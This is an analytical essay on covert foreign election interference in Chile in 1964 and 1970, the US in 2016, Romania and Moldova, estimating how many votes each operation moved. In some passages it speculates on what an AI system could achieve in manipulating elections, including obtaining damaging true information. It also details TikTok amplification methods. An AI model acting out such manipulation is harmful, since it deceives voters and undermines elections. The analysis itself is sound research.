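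The fullest account of the intervention is "Covert Action in Chile", a 1975 staff report printed in the Senate Select Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). The CIA spent more than $2.6 million to support Frei's election and paid for slightly more than half of his campaign. In total it spent nearly $4 million on some fifteen projects. American officials expected an electorate of about two and a quarter million, so the total came to well over $1.50 per voter.

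Some of the money paid for polling, voter registration and getting supporters to the polls. The CIA also ran its own operations among slum dwellers, peasants, union members and dissident Socialists. Its propaganda, a "scare campaign" aimed especially at women, used images of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads. In one week in June, a CIA-funded group produced 20 radio spots a day for Santiago and 44 provincial stations, and by the end of the month it was distributing 3,000 posters a day. Other material was falsely attributed to the Chilean Communist Party. A planning memorandum proposed buying some votes late in the campaign, if necessary.

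The Senate report states that the Americans did not tell Frei they were helping him. When payments to his party began in April 1962, the CIA kept the source secret from Frei and his party officials, according to the National Security Archive. But the Archive's *Selected Documents on the 1964 Election in Chile* (2004) shows that Frei's representatives took their accounts to the US embassy on 26 March 1964. They were spending $100,000 a month, wanted to spend $300,000, and asked the United States for the difference, about $1 million by election day. A week later, the committee that approved covert operations agreed to a $750,000 plan that would let Frei infer where the money came from but give him no proof.

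In May, Frei complained to an American diplomat that an intermediary had been talking carelessly about American money, and warned that any link between him and the money would be "fatal". He also wanted Julio Durán, the candidate of the centrist Radical Party, to stay in the race. Durán had little chance of winning, but Frei feared that if he withdrew, the Radicals might endorse Allende. Frei suggested that someone should subsidise Durán, and the CIA did fund him. The episode shows how a local partner can help a foreign power decide which candidates to fund.

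The United States also planned about $70 million in loans for 1964, more than 17 times the cost of the CIA's campaign. The loans were mainly meant to maintain government investment and keep unemployment low, and another $20 million in food aid was meant to help hold down prices. A food distribution programme already reached an estimated 2 million people, a quarter of the population. This was public aid with an undeclared electoral purpose, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Levin's categories.

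### Whether the CIA gave Frei his majority

Frei won 55.7 percent of the vote, Allende 38.6 and Durán 5. A CIA study concluded that American help had given Frei a clear majority instead of a plurality (first place with less than half the vote). The agency thought he would probably have become president without it. The Senate staff found no explanation in the documents for why a majority was worth so much effort.

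Even this claim requires a large effect, since to fall below 50 percent Frei would have had to lose nearly six points, more than twice Levin's average for covert help. The CIA was also judging its own work, sometimes by lenient standards. It considered its effort in the 1969 congressional elections a success because ten of the twelve candidates it backed won, even though the Christian Democrats' overall vote had fallen from 43 percent in 1965 to 31 percent.

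Lockhart credits Frei's victory to a change of alliances. The right had planned to run Durán as the joint candidate of the Radicals, Liberals and Conservatives. In March 1964, their coalition unexpectedly lost a congressional by-election in Curicó, where the left's candidate won with 39 percent of the vote. This frightened the Liberals and Conservatives into dropping Durán and backing Frei, even though Frei refused to change his programme for them.

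The 1963 municipal election results support this explanation. The Christian Democrats had won 23 percent, the Liberals 13.1 and the Conservatives 11.3, about 47 percent in total. The Radicals had won 21.6 percent, but Durán kept only 5. If all the Liberal and Conservative voters moved to Frei, he needed only about half of the Radicals who deserted Durán to reach his final share of the vote, so the result can be explained without assuming any American effect.

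But the Americans were also trying to build that coalition. The same memorandum that requested the $750,000 proposed paying Liberal and Conservative leaders to bring their supporters over to Frei, and the CIA had been helping his party grow since 1962. The memorandum predicted that most Conservatives and many Liberals would choose Frei anyway, so Lockhart has the better explanation of why he won. It is harder to tell whether American help added the last few points that gave him a majority.

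### Chile, 1970

Six years later, the United States was more reluctant to intervene. State Department officials doubted that it should be involved, and widespread suspicion that it had intervened in 1964 made another large operation risky. The Christian Democrats had moved left under a new candidate, Radomiro Tomic. The conservative candidate, Jorge Alessandri, looked like the front-runner. In March 1970, the committee overseeing covert action backed no candidate and approved only "spoiling" operations against Allende.

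The CIA spent between $800,000 and $1 million on the election. Most of the effort was propaganda, though the agency also tried to split the Radicals, who now supported Allende. The propaganda again linked him with violence and Stalinist repression. Painters had instructions to put a slogan evoking firing squads on 2,000 walls, and sympathetic journalists at *El Mercurio*, the leading newspaper, produced more than one editorial a day based on CIA guidance. The agency did not repeat the extensive polling and grassroots organising of 1964.

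Alessandri did receive money from American companies. The telephone company ITT, which feared that Allende would nationalise its Chilean business, gave at least $350,000 to Alessandri's campaign and the party that supported him. The CIA refused to handle ITT's money but advised the company on how to deliver it. Other American businesses gave a similar amount. The CIA estimated that Cuba had given about $350,000 to Allende's campaign. The Soviet Union also gave his campaign money, but the amount is unknown.

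Allende came first with 36.3 percent, ahead of Alessandri with 34.9 and Tomic with 27.8. His share was lower than in 1964, when he lost by 17 points, but two strong candidates now split the vote against him. The split also made a purely negative campaign less efficient, since a voter frightened away from Allende might choose Tomic instead of Alessandri.

Before Chile's Congress confirmed the result, President Nixon ordered the CIA to promote a military coup. The attempt failed after plotters fatally shot the army's commander, General René Schneider, and Allende took office. The United States then spent about $7 million on covert action in Chile, much of it to support opposition parties and newspapers, until the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. The Senate staff found no evidence of direct covert American involvement in that coup.

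The earlier help may also have weakened the Christian Democrats. Several officials told the Senate committee that the party did poorly in 1970 partly because the CIA had done much of its local organising in 1964, so it had not needed to build an organisation of its own. If they were right, helping a party win one election can leave it less able to fight the next.

### Partners and material leverage

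| | Italy 1948 | Chile 1964 | Chile 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Governing party, with the Church's network | Opposition party, joined by Liberal and Conservative voters | No candidate officially backed |
| Openness | Public threats and aid; secret party funds | Secret campaign; public aid with an undeclared purpose | Secret propaganda |
| Covert spending | Millions of dollars | Nearly $4 million | $0.8–1 million |
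| Material leverage | Aid, visas, ships, Trieste | Loans and food | None in the spoiling plan |
| Opposition to the left | Mostly behind one party | Mostly behind one candidate | Split between two candidates |
| Main rival's share against the left's | 48.5 to 31.0 | 55.7 to 38.6 | 34.9 to 36.3 |

In all three elections, the United States opposed much the same enemy with much the same message. In Chile, the CIA considered the scare campaign its most effective activity in 1964. A campaign on many of the same themes did not stop Allende in 1970, when the United States was no longer financing an opponent's organisation or supporting the economy to influence the election. In Italy, secret money seems to have achieved little for the party that lacked a strong organisation.

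These contrasts suggest that propaganda works better when the intervener controls something voters need, and when it has a partner who can turn fear of one side into votes for another. An AI system with only propaganda to offer would have neither advantage.

Three elections can't prove this, because the candidates, alliances, spending and use of aid all changed together between 1964 and 1970. Lockhart explains both results mainly by the alliances. The selection problem in Levin's data applies here too, since American officials chose partners that already had a good chance of winning. In 1970, they did less partly because Alessandri's position looked strong.

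The comparison also depends on a very close result. Allende finished 39,000 votes ahead of Alessandri, out of about 3 million. If 20,000 of his voters had chosen Alessandri instead, the 1970 operation would look like a case of cheap propaganda succeeding without an official partner.

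## Russia and the 2016 US presidential election

Russia interfered in the 2016 election between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump through two separate operations. Employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails and documents from Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party and arranged for their publication. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report for the Justice Department concludes that both operations were meant to help Trump. Neither used the loans, visas or threats that the United States had used in Italy and Chile, so 2016 more closely resembles what an AI system without a state's resources might attempt.

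The election was so close that a very small effect could have decided it. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of nearly 14 million, and Clinton needed all three states to win. She would have become president if about 39,000 of Trump's voters in those states, fewer than three in every thousand people who voted there, had chosen her instead. Because many things, including the weather, could have changed the result, it is more useful to ask how many votes each operation is likely to have moved than whether it could have been decisive.

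### The Internet Research Agency

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, funded the IRA. It began preparing its American operation in 2014, when two employees toured the United States to gather material. A planning document from May 2014 gave the goal as spreading "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". By February 2016, managers were telling staff to criticise Clinton at every opportunity but support Trump and Bernie Sanders, her rival for the Democratic nomination.

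The staff used invented groups like "Being Patriotic" and "Blacktivist" to build audiences around issues such as immigration, gun rights and police violence. They also organised dozens of real rallies. An employee would announce an event from a fake account, claim to be unable to attend, and recruit an American follower to run it. Some rallies drew hundreds of people and others almost nobody.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) puts the Internet Research Agency's costs at about $1.25 million a month. Elsewhere it gives the same figure as the budget of a wider programme that also operated inside Russia, so the American part must have cost less. The agency spent only about $100,000 on advertising over two years, and most of its work went into free posts.

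| Platform | Accounts identified | Posts | Estimated American audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 470 | About 80,000 | 29 million directly, up to 126 million in all |
| Instagram | 170 | About 120,000 | No estimate |
| Twitter | 3,814 | 10.4 million | About 32 million |

Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have had at least one IRA item in their feeds over two years. Most of them would have received it because a friend had liked or shared it. Someone who scrolled past a single post in 2015 counts as much as someone who read the IRA's pages every day.

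Much of the IRA's material wasn't about the election. In the ten weeks before the vote, its Twitter accounts posted about 176,000 tweets, of which Twitter classed about 15,000 (8.4 percent) as election-related. Americans sent about a billion tweets and retweets about the election between August 2015 and election day. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that race was the IRA's favourite subject and that its activity rose after the election, by 59 percent on Facebook and 238 percent on Instagram. Both findings are consistent with the IRA having aims well beyond electing Trump.

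The IRA's managers tracked likes, comments, shares and audience size, and presented the figures to Prigozhin. Employees who missed their posting quotas faced penalties. Neither the figures nor the quotas measured whether the IRA had changed any American's vote.

### Who had Russian tweets in their feeds

The best evidence on that question comes from a survey that began before anyone knew about the fake accounts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a panel of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April and late October 2016, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts, including retweets, from the accounts these people followed, and later searched them for posts from accounts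 that Twitter had identified as Russian.

About 63 percent of the panel had at least one IRA post in their feeds during the eight months before the election. The same share of all American adults on Twitter is the 32 million in the table. But 1 percent of the panel, about fifteen people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. On the study's figures, those fifteen people averaged about 30,000 Russian posts each in their feeds, while the least exposed 90 percent of the panel averaged about ten.

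In the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was most active, the average panel member's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median number of IRA posts was zero, so the average overstates how many appeared in a typical user's feed.

The people with the most exposure were also poor targets for persuasion. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway. The IRA had in effect built a large audience that already agreed with it, mainly through ordinary users who retweeted its posts to their followers.

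Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed their views or votes more between April and the election. They looked at positions on eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, political ideology, and how far apart people thought the two candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. They found none for voting either, whether they counted only switches between Clinton and Trump or also included people who moved to a third party or stayed home. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

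### What the Twitter study could have missed

The value of a finding of no measurable effect depends on the size of the effects it can rule out. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation. That limit is loose, since in the chatbot experiments by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, an effect of that size would correspond to between 6 and 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

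The voting estimate is tighter, with a 90 percent interval that runs from a loss of 1.15 points for Trump to a gain of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare the upper limit with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, which they describe as his closest win. Michigan was closer, at 0.23 points, but Wisconsin is the right comparison because it had the widest margin of the three states Clinton needed. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of 0.39 percent of voters would have erased Trump's lead in Wisconsin, and the interval does not exclude a switch of that size.

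Another reason the conclusion holds is that only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. If the true effect among them was at the top of the interval, and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a net 0.16 percent or so of the electorate would have switched. That would change the margin by a third of a point, enough to change the result in Michigan but not in Wisconsin. The IRA's tweets are therefore unlikely to have decided the election by changing the votes of people who had them in their feeds.

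Nobody has comparable data for Facebook, so the same can't be said there. About 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter, so an effect at the top of the interval estimated for Twitter would have been large enough to close the gap in Wisconsin. There is no particular reason to think the effect was that large, but no measurement rules it out.

The study is also observational. It didn't assign Russian tweets to people at random, and those who had many in their feeds differed from those who had none. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones, like Levin's comparisons within countries, can't correct for other things that changed in the meantime. For instance, a strong Republican who drifted back to Trump after a bitter primary might have done so even without the tweets.

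Another weakness is that the researchers knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which ones they read. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, the political scientist Joshua Tucker, who worked on the study, described the exposure figures as an upper limit. Counting unread posts as exposure would tend to hide a real effect, because some people in the "exposed" group had seen none of the posts. Tucker thought this was less of a problem because exposure was so concentrated that the measure probably separated people who saw many Russian tweets from people who saw none.

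Because exposure was so concentrated, the study's estimates depend heavily on the few people who saw the most posts, and most of them were committed Republicans. Anyone who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him by November. The study is therefore good evidence about the campaign the IRA ran, but much weaker evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

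The panel study also provides little evidence about particular groups. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the IRA targeted African Americans more than any other group, and one possible aim was to discourage them from voting for Clinton. A representative panel of this size would contain fewer than 200 Black respondents, too few to detect a small fall in turnout.

### The stolen emails

The GRU's operation began in March 2016 with emails to Clinton's staff that appeared to come from trusted senders. One gave the hackers access to the account of John Podesta, her campaign chairman. In April, they used an employee's stolen password to enter the network of the Democratic committee that runs congressional campaigns, and from there reached the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The Senate's investigation found, in a later volume, that President Vladimir Putin ordered the hacking and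 leaking (Setzer, 2020, *Senate Intelligence Committee Releases Final Volume of Russian Election Interference Report*).

At first the GRU published the material itself, through a website called DCLeaks and an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0. Its officers offered reporters early access to files and sent 2.5 gigabytes of data about Florida to a blogger who covered the state's politics. In June, WikiLeaks, an organisation already famous for publishing secret documents, asked Guccifer 2.0 for new material and wrote that publishing it on WikiLeaks would "have a much higher impact than what you are doing".

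On 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 DNC emails and documents. Some of the emails showed party officials favouring Clinton over Sanders, and the party's chair announced her resignation two days later. On 7 October, WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails, less than an hour after the release of a recording of Trump talking crudely about women. Over the next month it released more than 50,000 documents in 33 batches, which gave reporters new material almost every day until the election.

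In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, made the best-known case that the Russian interference mattered. She argues that the leaks worked mainly by changing what American journalists covered. The Podesta emails gave them a story about Clinton's honesty to cover alongside the recording of Trump, when his campaign was in serious trouble. The emails included excerpts from speeches that Clinton had given to banks for large fees and refused to publish.

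Those excerpts then reached the presidential debates. In the second debate, a moderator asked about Clinton's remark that a politician needs both a public and a private position. In the third, another moderator asked about her stated dream of open borders. More than 65 million people watched each debate on television. Jamieson cites survey data in which viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

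This route avoided most of the IRA's limitations. The material was genuine, so journalists could report it under their own names, and Clinton's campaign could not simply deny it. It reached a national audience, including undecided voters, that the Russians did not have to build themselves.

Hendrix also points to Jamieson's argument that FBI director James Comey relied on forged Russian documents when deciding how to speak publicly about the investigation of Clinton's private email server. If so, a deception aimed at a single official may have affected coverage that millions of voters saw. But Comey had other reasons for speaking publicly, and it is hard to know what he would have done without the documents.

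### How much the leaks could have changed

Jamieson shows a plausible way the leaks could have influenced voters, but not how many votes they changed. People choose whether to watch debates, and those who do may already be changing their minds for other reasons. They also see ninety minutes of other material, which could have influenced them. Viewers polled after the second and third debates generally judged Clinton the winner, so the leaked excerpts may have reduced her gains without lowering her support overall.

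The timing of changes in the polls doesn't settle whether the leaks reduced Clinton's support. Her lead in the national polls grew in the ten days after the first Podesta emails appeared, when the recording of Trump was also in the news, and shrank later in October. On 28 October, Comey told Congress that the FBI was examining newly found emails related to the server investigation. Many voters probably heard about "Clinton's emails" throughout the autumn without distinguishing the ones Russia had stolen from the ones the FBI was investigating. It is close to impossible to separate the effects of the two in survey data.

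Tucker raised a more general objection in his interview with Hendrix. Even if one Russian tweet had prompted a news story that millions of people saw, that would be one story on one night, compared with all the other political news those people saw during a long campaign. The same reasoning applies to the leaks, but less strongly, because they supplied stories for weeks.

Levin devoted a chapter of his 2020 book to the Russian intervention. The reviewer Kyle Scott says Levin used it as a case study of the effects of interference, alongside West Germany in 1953 and Israel in 1992. Lemke complains that Levin takes the spread of the leaks through WikiLeaks for granted, without asking how it affects his theory.

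Levin's historical average implies that Russia decided the 2016 election, if the operation was covert and 2016 was a typical case. On those assumptions, it would have reduced the vote share of the party in power by about 2.3 points. That is three times Trump's margin in Wisconsin, even if none of the lost votes went to him. In an election this close, almost any positive average would give the same result. However, the interval for covert interventions includes zero. The operation also may not have been covert in Levin's sense, since two federal agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for the hacking before the vote.

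Another difficulty is that Levin's average comes from interventions with a willing local partner. Mueller's investigation did not establish that Trump's campaign conspired or coordinated with the Russian government, but it found that the campaign welcomed the leaks and expected to benefit from them. WikiLeaks, the press and the campaign each spread the material for their own reasons, and together they did some of what a partner would normally do. This depended on the GRU having stolen something of interest.

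The leaks are therefore more likely than the IRA's tweets to have changed a meaningful number of votes. A shift of a few tenths of a point in the vote would be unsurprising for a story that ran for a month, and could have decided the election. But a shift that small would be far too small to detect in polls, so the claim that the leaks elected Trump will probably remain impossible to prove or refute.

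### More posts or better material

The IRA's experience is a reason not to treat output as a measure of influence when forecasting the effects of AI. On Twitter, 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the posts that appeared in the panel's feeds, while thousands of others contributed very little. Some later Russian operations have used AI to produce more posts and accounts, but the IRA already had plenty of both and lacked the attention of people who might change their minds.

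AI could also help by, for example, making every account as engaging as the most successful few, or by replacing posts with conversations. Neither would guarantee an audience of undecided voters. The leaks avoided this problem because other people wanted to publish them, which suggests that a capable AI system might achieve more by finding damaging true information than by writing propaganda. Its success would then depend on whether such information existed, could be stolen, and was covered by journalists.

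### Trust in elections

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation, even if it changed no votes, may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. Anyone who believed that a few people in St Petersburg had decided an American election could conclude that elections are easy to corrupt. Tucker thinks this belief may have made it easier for Trump's supporters to accept his false claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election.

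The IRA stated in its planning documents that it wanted to weaken trust, which is good evidence of its intent, but the evidence that it succeeded is much weaker. Tucker himself described the link to 2020 as speculation, and the Twitter study did not measure trust in elections. Tucker also doubts that the Russians planned to be caught so that Americans would exaggerate Russia's power.

The argument also has a gap, because the people most inclined to believe that Russia had put Trump in office were his opponents, while those who rejected the 2020 result were mostly his supporters. For one belief to have encouraged the other, the general idea that elections are easy to rig would have had to spread across party lines. Talk of Russian interference may have made Trump's later claims more believable, but he was already saying that the system was rigged before the 2016 vote, when few Americans had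 heard of the IRA.

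## Detection and response in Romania and Moldova

The result of the 2016 American election stood despite Russian operations to influence it. In Romania in 2024, judges who suspected a similar operation cancelled a presidential election after the first round. Moldova's police found a larger and better documented scheme that same autumn, but they found it before the vote, and the government went ahead with the election.

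### Georgescu's first-round win

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, entered Romania's presidential race in October 2024, declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online. Polls put him below 1 percent between 30 October and 5 November, and at 10.6 percent by 20–21 November. He came first in the 24 November vote with 22.94 percent, more than 2 million votes. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European opposition politician, also reached the run-off with 19.18 percent, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

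Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI (2024), attributed this rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok. VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, accepted in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) that the campaign was coordinated, but added that heavy exposure online is not enough to explain a vote.

The polls are also an unreliable measure of how much Georgescu gained. The last one, three days before the election, showed him with less than half of his final share. Either many voters decided in those last three days, or pollsters had been undercounting his supporters for some time. If they had, he started from a higher level and rose less than the polls showed.

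### How the TikTok campaign worked

TikTok has nearly 9 million users in Romania, a country of 19 million. Its algorithm chooses most of what they watch, so a candidate can reach people who have never followed him. According to the SRI, nearly 25,000 accounts supporting Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until 11 November. Each account used its own internet address, which made the network hard to trace.

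Organisers on Telegram and Discord, some of whose channels dated from September 2022, handed out finished clips and told volunteers to re-edit them so that TikTok would treat them as original. They also told volunteers to post comments praising Georgescu, with particular hashtags and emojis, under popular posts, including those of rival candidates. The many comments looked like a growing trend, and TikTok began recommending Georgescu to people who had been watching something else. In one week, videos with the hashtag #calingeorgescu got 73.2 million views, about eight per Romanian user, although some must have come from fake accounts and viewers abroad.

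The organisers also used influencers with no particular interest in politics. More than a hundred of them accepted money through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform, to urge people to vote and to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. The rate was about 390 lei (€78) for an account with 20,000 followers. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. VIGINUM believes the influencers did not know what they were part of. Romania's Interior Ministry (MAI) identified about 130 influencer accounts involved, most of which had not marked the videos as paid.

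Influencers who openly backed Georgescu also received money. Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian citizen, gave them at least $381,000 through TikTok's gift feature in the month before the vote. Prosecutors have since accused him of bribing voters with a total of $879,000, according to VSquare.

Journalists at the Romanian outlet Recorder later tested the basic method by using a few thousand fake accounts to give a TikTok account a million views and thousands of comments. TikTok soon began suggesting the account to real users. The Romanian method was much better at reaching strangers than the Russian tweets of 2016, which had mostly reached committed Republicans. It required volunteers, old accounts and small payments, but no advanced AI.

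### Russian direction and domestic money

The coordination, fake accounts and hidden payments are well established, but it is much less clear who organised and paid for them. TikTok reported removing 27,199 fake accounts that had mainly promoted a domestic far-right party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), and "to a lesser extent" Georgescu. CheckFirst's *Ads, Influence, and Democracy* (2024) describes a network of Facebook pages and websites that also promoted AUR more than Georgescu.

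VIGINUM concluded in February 2025 that the sponsor was still unknown. It relied mainly on the declassified Romanian notes and other people's research, but it investigated one firm itself, FA Agency, which had offered influencers €1,000 per video. It found technical links between FA Agency, a gambling-marketing company with a Polish branch, and an advertising firm in Kyiv whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. He would be an unlikely partner for Moscow, although a marketing firm may not know or care who its client is.

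Some of the money behind Georgescu's exposure apparently came from a party that wanted him to lose. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, describes a report by the investigative outlet Snoop.ro that the National Liberal Party had paid for the influencer campaign through the agency Kensington Communication. The agency denied promoting Georgescu, saying in Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* that its hashtag was "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed this to "balance and verticality" on FameUp without its involvement. The Liberals had their own candidate, so Georgescu's supporters most likely hijacked a bland campaign about voting.

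The case for Russian involvement grew stronger in September 2025, when the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, blamed Russia for a large campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation around the election. President Nicușor Dan acknowledged that the authorities had not previously had proof of Russian interference through advertising. According to Dan, accounts and companies from Russia took part in the disinformation, and he estimated that Georgescu benefited from €20 million in undeclared money (Dumitrescu, *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*). Florența also alleges that Georgescu had ties to Moscow from 2021 through Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader (Romania Insider, *Romania’s general prosecutor points to early connections between Russia and Horațiu Potra*, 2025).

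These findings make it likely that Russia helped, but they don't publicly establish that Moscow planned the surge on TikTok, hired the influencers or supplied Peșchir's money. Levin's definition requires a deliberate act by a foreign state, so the Russian advertising would probably count, but the most effective part of the campaign might not.

The criminal trials are unlikely to settle the matter. Georgescu, Potra and 20 others went on trial on 9 September 2026, but the charges concern an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment (Mediafax, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*, 2026). In November, police brought Georgescu from detention to a separate trial for fascist propaganda (Ciobanu, *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*, 2026).

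The European Commission has been investigating TikTok's conduct in the Romanian election under the EU's Digital Services Act since December 2024, and could fine the company up to 6 percent of its global turnover. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026. The Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's recommendations draw users into harmful "rabbit holes" does not settle whether the company broke the Act in the Romanian election.

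### The annulment and the rerun

Romanian officials noticed part of the problem before the vote. On 20 November, the Central Electoral Bureau told TikTok that videos promoting Georgescu lacked the code that Romanian law requires on campaign material. TikTok replied that it had blocked them in Romania, but the SRI found them still accessible. In late November, TikTok also removed a pro-Georgescu network that EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, describes as modest, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers in total.

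Romania's security council discussed the intelligence on 28 November, four days after the first round. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on 4 December, and on 6 December the Court unanimously annulled the entire election. The run-off was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already started voting.

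*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the Court's reasons. The judges said that hidden online promotion involving AI had misinformed voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. His videos lacked the required campaign markings, so they got better treatment on social media than his rivals' did. He had also reported a campaign budget of zero, which the intelligence notes contradicted.

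Before the vote on 24 November, the Romanian state could have publicised the network, pressed TikTok to label or remove the videos, and asked who was paying for them. Those steps would have done little harm even if officials were wrong about Russia's involvement. After the vote, the Constitutional Court could only accept the result or annul it.

In March 2025, the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, the leader of AUR, campaigned as his ally and won the first round on 4 May with 41 percent. Dan, then the mayor of Bucharest and a pro-European independent, beat him in the run-off on 18 May by 53.6 percent to 46.4.

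Fake promotion continued after the annulment. Shortly before the rerun, the Romanian research group EFOR found 600 videos from inauthentic networks that had together collected more than 100 million views in a month (*The inauthentic network industry*, 2025). Of these, 270 promoted Simion and 180 promoted Crin Antonescu, the governing parties' candidate. EFOR concluded that politicians had used Georgescu's campaign as a model.

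The model did not work for everyone. Antonescu failed to reach the run-off. Victor Ponta, a former prime minister, gained 100,000 TikTok followers in one week while Dan gained about 30,000, but Ponta won only 13 percent of the vote, compared with Dan's 21 percent.

### Whether the annulment did more harm than the interference

Many people who disliked Georgescu also disliked the ruling. Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, condemned it as an attack on democracy. The Verfassungsblog legal commentary *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and notes that the same Court had declined to annul the vote four days earlier. The judges had acted on their own initiative, using intelligence that Georgescu had no real opportunity to contest. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned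 against annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

Critics who think the annulment did more damage than the interference can point out that the campaign may have misled some voters, but the Court discarded the ballots of more than 9 million, most of whom had not voted for Georgescu. The annulment also gave his supporters a real grievance. Georgescu and the far-right parties called the ruling a judicial coup, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute.

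Defenders of the annulment reply that an election has to be fair as well as free. A candidate who reports no spending while others secretly pay to promote him has broken the rules whether the money is Russian or Romanian, so the ruling does not depend entirely on proof of Russian direction. If the Court had let the result stand, a president who owed his position to hidden money might have held office for five years. The rerun was also a real contest, in which the far-right candidate won the first round.

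This reply is more persuasive in showing that rules were broken than in justifying the decision to cancel the election. Courts do not usually cancel a national election because one candidate broke the rules on spending and labelling. To justify doing so, the judges needed good reason to think the breaches had changed who reached the run-off, but they did not estimate how many votes were affected. The later ban on Georgescu also weakens the claim that the rerun restored voters' choice.

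Public trust clearly suffered, but it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the manipulation and how much from the official response. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that the annulment badly damaged Romanians' trust in the democratic process. VIGINUM lists lost confidence in elections among the main harms of the manipulation. Some of that loss must have come from the official response, and publishing better evidence before the first round would have prevented much of it.

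### Bought votes in Moldova

Moldova, a former Soviet republic of about 2.4 million people, held the first round of a presidential election on 20 October 2024, along with a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into its constitution. Russia's most important Moldovan partner was Ilan Shor, a businessman whom a Moldovan court had convicted over the theft of about $1 billion from the country's banks. He had fled the country and was working from Moscow. Moldova's Constitutional Court had banned his party in 2023.

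Shor publicly offered money to people who would register with his campaign and persuade others to vote against the EU. His organisers recruited supporters in person and over Telegram, and paid them through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under Western sanctions. Moldova's police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, said more than 138,000 Moldovans had received about $39 million in September and October. That is roughly $280 each, more than the average monthly pension.

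The Moldovan scheme was expensive even by Cold War standards. The payments came to about $26 for every vote cast in the referendum, while the CIA's 1964 campaign in Chile cost a little under $1.80 per expected voter, or about $18 in 2024 prices.

"Yes" won with 50.35 percent, a margin of about 10,500 out of nearly 1.5 million votes. Most voters inside the country chose "no", but the votes of Moldovans abroad gave "yes" the win. Two weeks later the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won re-election with 55 percent against Alexandr Stoianoglo, whom the pro-Russian Socialists supported.

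Moldovan police knew about the scheme well before the referendum. In April they seized more than $1 million in cash from passengers who had travelled from Moscow, and in early October they announced that some 130,000 people had received money in September. Moldova detected interference earlier than Romania did, but this did not stop the payments, because its police could not close accounts at a bank in Russia.

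Before the vote, Meta removed a network of fake accounts and pages that targeted Russian speakers in Moldova and criticised Sandu. In 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered participants about $170 a month to post pro-Russian material, some of which they wrote with ChatGPT. The BBC linked the network to Shor, traced its money to Promsvyazbank, and found at least 90 TikTok accounts with a total of 23 million views since the start of that year.

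### Moldova's response in 2025

Moldova's government had almost a year to prepare for the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Police fined thousands of people for accepting money. In August a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, the governor of the autonomous region of Gagauzia, to seven years in prison for channelling Russian money to Shor's party. On 22 September, police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged plot to cause unrest. Two days before the vote, the election commission excluded two pro-Russian parties over illegal financing.

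Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity won 50.2 percent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The pro-Russian Patriotic Bloc came second with 24.2 percent. Sandu's party had won 52.8 percent in 2021, so its share fell by less than three points in four years, despite what Sandu described as Russian spending of hundreds of millions of euros.

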